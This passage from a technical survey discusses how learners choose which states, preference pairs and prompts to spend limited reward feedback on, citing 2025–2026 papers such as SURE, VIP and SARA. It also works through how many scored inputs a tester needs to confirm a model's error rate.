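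3. The teacher demonstrates only the selected prompts, and the learner trains a new model that is right on at least three quarters of prompts selected in this way.
4. After about log(1/ε) rounds, the models answer new prompts by vote.

If the models made independent errors and were each right 75 percent of the time, a majority vote of 19 would be wrong 0.9 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 33 less than 0.1 percent. The selection in step 2 is meant to give similar accuracy without independence. Each round needs about 4d demonstrations because its target error is always one quarter, so the saving grows as the overall target becomes stricter. With d = 100, and ignoring other constants and logarithms, reaching an error of about 1 percent takes 7,600 demonstrations over 19 rounds, compared with 10,000 if the teacher demonstrates every prompt. Reaching 0.1 percent takes 13,200 over 33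 rounds, compared with 100,000.

The number of prompts still grows like 1/ε because the remaining mistakes become harder to find, as with rare positives in active learning. Here the checker finds them, so the learner needs the more expensive teacher only after a mistake has been found. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore need no assumption about the distribution of prompts. But the checker can't fully replace the teacher. According to earlier work they cite, learning from final answers alone can require more examples as the reasoning gets longer, and it can be computationally intractable.

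If every step of the reasoning has to match the teacher's, the number of demonstrations goes back up to about d/ε, because a checker of final answers can't detect mistakes in the steps. The main theorem assumes a perfect checker, a single correct answer to each prompt, and models that always give the same response to the same prompt.

Models that sample their responses are guaranteed to succeed at least 60 percent of the time on all but a share ε of prompts. If each prompt has only one correct answer, the user can raise this success rate by sampling repeatedly and taking the most common answer. Getting from 60 to 99 percent can take about 130 samples per prompt, which requires more computation whenever the model is used but no further demonstrations.

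The same selection method works without a teacher if the base model gives the correct reasoning a probability of at least α on every prompt. The learner searches for correct responses by sampling from the base model and checking the answers. Searching on every prompt takes about d/(αε) checker calls, while searching only on the selected prompts takes about d/α + d/ε. The second count is Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's bound for outcome rewards with d in place of 1/γ². Rajaraman and colleagues' result requires no margin, but it relies on a vote among many models, so answering a new prompt takes more computation.

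## Choosing what to score and checking the result, 2025 and 2026

Developers can often collect only a fixed amount of feedback and have to decide what to use it on. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare ways of deciding this for recorded behaviour in simulated environments, pairs of responses for people to judge, and prompts whose answers a program can check.

### Buying rewards for recorded data

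In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) studied offline reinforcement learning, where the learner can't act in the environment and has only a record of states, actions and next states, with no rewards. The learner can obtain the rewards at a limited number of states, called the budget here, and assumes a reward of zero everywhere else. The number of inputs is therefore fixed, and the budget sets the scored fraction, which is the share of distinct states whose rewards the learner obtains.

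A comparison of five selection rules over 100 runs, including random selection as a baseline, found none that was best in every task. In CliffWalk, a standard grid task, the learner queried the reward at 30 percent of the states. Its average return was −93 when it favoured states that its current policy visited often, and −1,275 when it chose at random. In TwoRooms, where the route to the goal passes through a bottleneck, random selection did better, with a return of 0.5 compared with 0.1 for the other rules. The bottleneck states are important but rare in the record, so rules that favour common states tend to miss them.

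All five rules fell well short of the best possible choice at small budgets. In a task called Graph, having rewards for the best choice of 10 percent of the states gives a return of 7.0, close to the 8.0 from having rewards for 90 percent. The learner doesn't know which 10 percent to choose, and the best of the five rules reached only 3.8.

Choosing which states to score can use more feedback than it saves. Trying every set of 25 states out of 50 takes about 10^14 policy evaluations. Adding whichever state helps most, one at a time, takes only 950 and usually comes close to the best choice. But each evaluation reveals a policy's true expected return, which is also reward feedback. Chaudhari and colleagues count these evaluations separately, as a training cost. The evaluations are easier to justify if the learner can reuse the selection, and they found that selections made on one dataset also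 worked well on others from the same environment.

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, let the learner keep the rewards it requests and fit a reward model to them. The model then fills in the missing rewards, minus a penalty where its predictions are uncertain. Their bound on the lost return is the sum of two terms. The first depends only on the recorded data, so requesting more rewards can't reduce it. The second depends on how uncertain the reward model's predictions are in the states the best policy would visit.

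The learner doesn't know the best policy, so their method, SURE, favours states from which its current policy is likely to reach states of high estimated value. If u is the reward model's uncertainty about a state and action, the method buys the reward with the highest value of

**reachability × u²/(1 + u²).**

A reward model can predict many rewards from a few labels. In one test, rewards were an exact linear function of eight known features, so eight well-chosen labels could in principle determine every reward. With 48 states and 4,096 recorded transitions, SURE needed 12 labels to reach 95 percent of the return from full feedback, while random selection needed 132.

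The next table covers three tasks in which the learner also had to learn the features. It shows the percentage of distinct states whose rewards the learner had to query to reach 80, 90 and 95 percent of the return achieved with full feedback, based on 50 runs.

| Task and recorded transitions | Selection | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, 2 million | SURE | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
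| | Random | 1.22 | 1.79 | 2.25 |
| Large maze, 4 million | SURE | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| | Random | 2.38 | 2.70 | 2.88 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated running), 200,000 | SURE | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| | Random | 0.36 | 2.65 | 7.06 |

Random selection is a weak baseline. At the 95 percent level, the strongest competing method in each task needed 1.6 to 4.3 times as many rewards as SURE.

This is the only experiment in this section that measures the scored fraction as the target tightens. Raising the target from 80 to 95 percent makes the permitted shortfall four times smaller, and SURE then needs 2.4 to 4 times as many rewards. The scored fraction rises by the same factor because the dataset is fixed. In Kong and Yang's theory, the fraction falls because a stricter target also requires more exploration, which increases T. The table therefore shows how Q grows, but not how Q/T would change if the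 learner collected as much data as each target required. The target is also an average return, so meeting it doesn't show on what share of inputs the learner behaves well.

### Choosing comparisons near a tie

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start with a pool of prompts, each with two responses, and choose which pairs people should compare. The learner has to predict the preferred response in every pair. Many earlier methods query the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun also take the size of the difference into account and query the pair with the highest value of

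**uncertainty − |estimated difference|.**

Suppose the learner estimates one difference as 2.0 ± 1.5 and another as 0.2 ± 0.6. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, which is enough to determine which response people prefer. The second range includes zero. The formula gives −0.5 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second, so the learner queries the second.

This can save many comparisons. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, and the reward difference is 1 in all of them except one, where it is a small gap Δ. A method that considers only uncertainty spreads its queries almost evenly and needs about d/Δ² comparisons, while Zhao and Jun's method needs about d + 1/Δ². With d = 100 and Δ = 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner that may be wrong on one pair in 100 could leave the near-tie unsettled and stop after about 100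 comparisons, half as many as Zhao and Jun's method needs to get every pair right.

Zhao and Jun's guarantee for general problems applies to a more elaborate algorithm that collects its main set of labels twice. Their proof uses a confidence bound that is valid only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the answers used to fit the model. After choosing all the pairs, the algorithm therefore requests new answers to the same comparisons and fits the final model to those.

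They tested the simpler method on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses. A small language model supplied fixed features, and the learner trained only a linear reward model on them, requesting labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other selection methods given the same number of labels. One method that ignored the labels when choosing pairs did well early and then stopped improving, while one that always queried the closest pair started slowly and caught up later.

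Zhao and Jun also used the trained reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models rated the new method's choices above those of all five baselines, though some differences were within the margin of error.

Another experiment came closer to measuring the required fraction. It used 100 artificial pairs, 40 of them with small differences, and reported the share of pairs that each method had settled after 10,048 and 20,000 labels. A practical version of the more elaborate algorithm settled the most pairs at both points. But each pair received at least 100 labels on average, so the experiment shows how to divide repeated queries among pairs, not how many pairs a learner can leave unscored.

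### Why some groups of responses give no gradient

When developers train language models on problems with checkable answers, they often generate a group of responses to each prompt. A checker gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward to get that response's advantage. It makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

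If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct responses have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0. The gradient is a sum of terms multiplied by these advantages, so the prompt contributes nothing to it. This happens because the algorithm compares responses within a group. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's learner makes no such comparison, so it can still learn from a prompt on which every response is correct.

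If a response is correct with probability p, a group of k responses is mixed with probability

**1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k.**

For k = 8, the chance that a group is mixed is 99 percent at p = 0.5, 57 percent at p = 0.1 and 8 percent at p = 0.01. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 26 percent of groups were mixed with eight responses per prompt, so nearly three quarters of the rewards had no effect on the model. A common remedy, dynamic sampling, generates and scores full groups for extra prompts and discards the ones that aren't mixed. In the paper's experiments, this took about four times as many responses.

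### Dividing a response budget between prompts

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, choose each group's size before generating it. Their method, VIP, is meant to reduce gradient noise. In one of the two training algorithms they analyse, a prompt with n responses contributes variance proportional to p(1 − p)/(n − 1). One more response reduces this by about p(1 − p)/(n − 1)². The total variance is lowest when this reduction is the same for every prompt, so n − 1 should be proportional to √(p(1 − p)).

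For example, if 16 responses are divided between a prompt with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.01, the formula gives about 13 to the first and 3 to the second. This lowers the total variance by 31 percent compared with eight each. VIP predicts p from earlier results on similar prompts.

Nguyen and colleagues trained three models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with a budget that averaged 8 or 16 responses per problem. The baseline divided the same budget equally among the problems. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and averaged the accuracy over 32 attempts. VIP's average was higher than the baseline's in 19 of 24 comparisons and lower in three. In one of the largest gains, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 9.7 percent on the 2024 problems with VIP, compared with 3.4 percent with the baseline.

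The individual gains are less reliable than the overall pattern. When the baseline's budget doubled, the same model's accuracy fell from 3.4 to 3.0 percent, and a larger model's fell from 18 to 14.8 percent. More responses should not make training worse, so chance differences between runs may be as large as many of the gains.

Nomand and colleagues decide whether to keep a prompt while generating its group of responses. Their method, SARA, starts with two responses and adds more one at a time. It keeps the prompt once there is at least one correct and one wrong response. If all n responses so far have the same result, it calculates the probability that a full group of k would be mixed. It assumes that all success rates were equally likely at the start, which makes this probability (k − n)/(k + 1). SARA drops the prompt when the probability falls below 0.45, which for k = 8 happens after four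 identical results. It then generates the remaining responses for new prompts instead.

The table shows their results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model after 300 training steps, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. DPS is an earlier method that uses past results to predict which prompts will give mixed groups.

| Method | Accuracy | Responses generated and scored |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 46.5% | 150,000 |
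| DPS | 53.1% | 150,000 |
| Dynamic sampling | 54.0% | 630,000 |
| SARA | 53.3% | 490,000 |
| SARA with DPS | 54.9% | 210,000 |

SARA used 22 percent fewer responses than dynamic sampling, but more than three times as many as DPS, which was almost as accurate. Combining SARA with DPS is more impressive. Every method ran for the same number of steps, so the table doesn't show how accurate equal groups would be with 490,000 responses. The code is promised only on publication, so these figures are provisional.

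VIP and SARA shift effort away from prompts that the model rarely solves. A prompt with a 1 percent success rate produces four failures in a row 96 percent of the time, and SARA then drops it. This makes sense if the goal is to improve average accuracy quickly. But if the required fraction is close to one, the model also has to learn those prompts, so the check-then-search learner uses most of its queries on them.

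With VIP, the share of test problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose in 20 of 24 comparisons, so the results don't show clear harm to the hardest problems. However, solving a problem once in 32 attempts is a very low standard.

### Paid rewards and computation

SURE and Zhao and Jun's method both reduce the number of rewards a learner has to collect, which matters most when people provide them, but both need more computation. In its basic form, SURE retrains the policy after every new label. Both experiments used rewards that already existed, so they estimate the reduction by simulation.

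With VIP and SARA, a program provides the rewards, and most of the cost is computation. In Nguyen and colleagues' timings for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, generating responses took 2,781 seconds per training step and updating the model took 264. VIP aims to learn more from the same number of responses and rewards. SARA uses fewer of both than dynamic sampling, and mostly saves computation. If experts scored the responses, the 22 percent reduction would also mean paying for fewer scores, but training would have to wait for those scores several times per step.

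Both methods score every prompt in a batch. VIP generates at least three responses to each prompt, and SARA generates two. SARA also needs more prompts. If 26 percent of prompts give mixed groups, filling a batch with 64 such groups takes about 250 prompts instead of 64.

### Confirming that the model is good enough

A learner may need few rewards to become accurate, but more to show that it is. Suppose a tester wants to confirm good behaviour on a share 1 − ε of inputs. The tester draws m fresh inputs and scores one response to each. For now, suppose that the learner always gives the same response to the same input. If it fails on more than a share ε of inputs, the probability that it passes on all m is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, the tester needs about

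**m = ln(1/δ)/ε scored inputs without a failure.**

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 300 samples are needed. Confirming good behaviour on 99.9 percent of inputs takes about 3,000. Greater confidence requires a smaller increase, since lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the 300 only to about 690.

The threshold learner from the early work on active learning needed only nine labels to reach an error of 1 percent, because it assumed that some threshold classifies every input correctly. Confirming that error without this assumption requires labeling 299 fresh inputs. For an error of 0.1 percent, learning takes 12 labels and confirming takes 2,995.

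Confirming the result can therefore keep the scored fraction from falling to zero. In many of the earlier bounds, the number of training inputs also grows like 1/ε. The examples with a margin of 0.1 use 100/ε training inputs, and the test adds about 3/ε scored inputs. That is about 3 percent of the number of training inputs at any ε, even if the learner could train without requesting any rewards.

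The test with 300 inputs also rejects many learners that meet the target. A learner that fails on 0.5 percent of inputs has only a 22 percent chance of passing. The tester can decide in advance to allow one failure, but then needs 473 inputs for the same confidence. The tester needs about 3,100 inputs, with up to 22 failures allowed, to accept a learner that fails on 0.5 percent of inputs 95 percent of the time and reject one that fails on 1 percent just as often.

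Errors by the reward oracle make the test harder to pass. If a checker wrongly rejects 1 percent of good responses, even a perfect learner has a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 inputs without a recorded failure. People may have to score apparent failures again, at added cost. At the roughly 16 dollars per judgment in JudgmentBench, scoring 300 responses once costs about 4,800 dollars, and scoring 3,000 costs about 48,000 dollars.

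Reusing a test also requires more inputs. If a developer tests 20 candidate models on the same inputs and picks one that passes, the formula becomes ln(20/δ)/ε, or about 600 inputs for ε = 0.01. If the developer trains on those inputs between tests, the guarantee no longer holds.

A cheap judge can reduce the number of expert scores a tester has to pay for, if the tester knows what share of failures the judge misses. Suppose the judge flags 5 percent of inputs and catches every failure. The tester still draws 300 inputs, but experts score only the 15 or so that the judge flags. If the judge catches only half of the failures, the tester needs about 600 inputs and 30 expert scores. But measuring the share missed requires a sample of known failures, and finding them takes many expert scores when failures are rare.

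### Testing requirements and examples

A model may also have to satisfy many separate requirements, such as rules about medical advice or confidential information. In October 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua introduced a two-level budget for this problem. It counts sampled requirements and examples separately. A standard probability calculation, not taken from their work, shows why the two counts differ.

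Suppose a model breaks a requirement if it fails on more than a share t of the examples for that requirement. The tester wants to confirm that the model breaks at most a share ε of the requirements:

1. The tester draws ln(2/δ)/ε requirements at random. If the model breaks more than a share ε of them, this sample misses every broken requirement with probability at most δ/2.
2. For each requirement, the tester scores ln(2/δ)/t examples. If the requirement is broken, all of its examples pass with probability at most δ/2.
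3. A model that breaks too many requirements therefore passes the whole test with probability at most δ.

For ε = 0.05, t = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the tester needs 74 requirements with 369 examples each, or about 27,300 scored examples. The tester could instead draw a new requirement for every example. If the model breaks more than 5 percent of requirements, each example then reveals a failure with probability above 0.05 × 0.01. About 6,000 examples without a failure are enough, but the tester must draw about 6,000 requirements instead of 74. If experts have to write each requirement, the first design may be cheaper even though it needs more than four times as many scores.

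The same calculation applies to a model that samples its responses, with inputs in place of requirements and repeated responses in place of examples. Suppose the model must succeed at least 90 percent of the time on 99 percent of inputs. A tester who scores one response per input needs about 3,000 inputs, and therefore 3,000 rewards, without a failure. Scoring ten responses per input reduces the number of inputs to about 460 but raises the number of rewards to 4,600.
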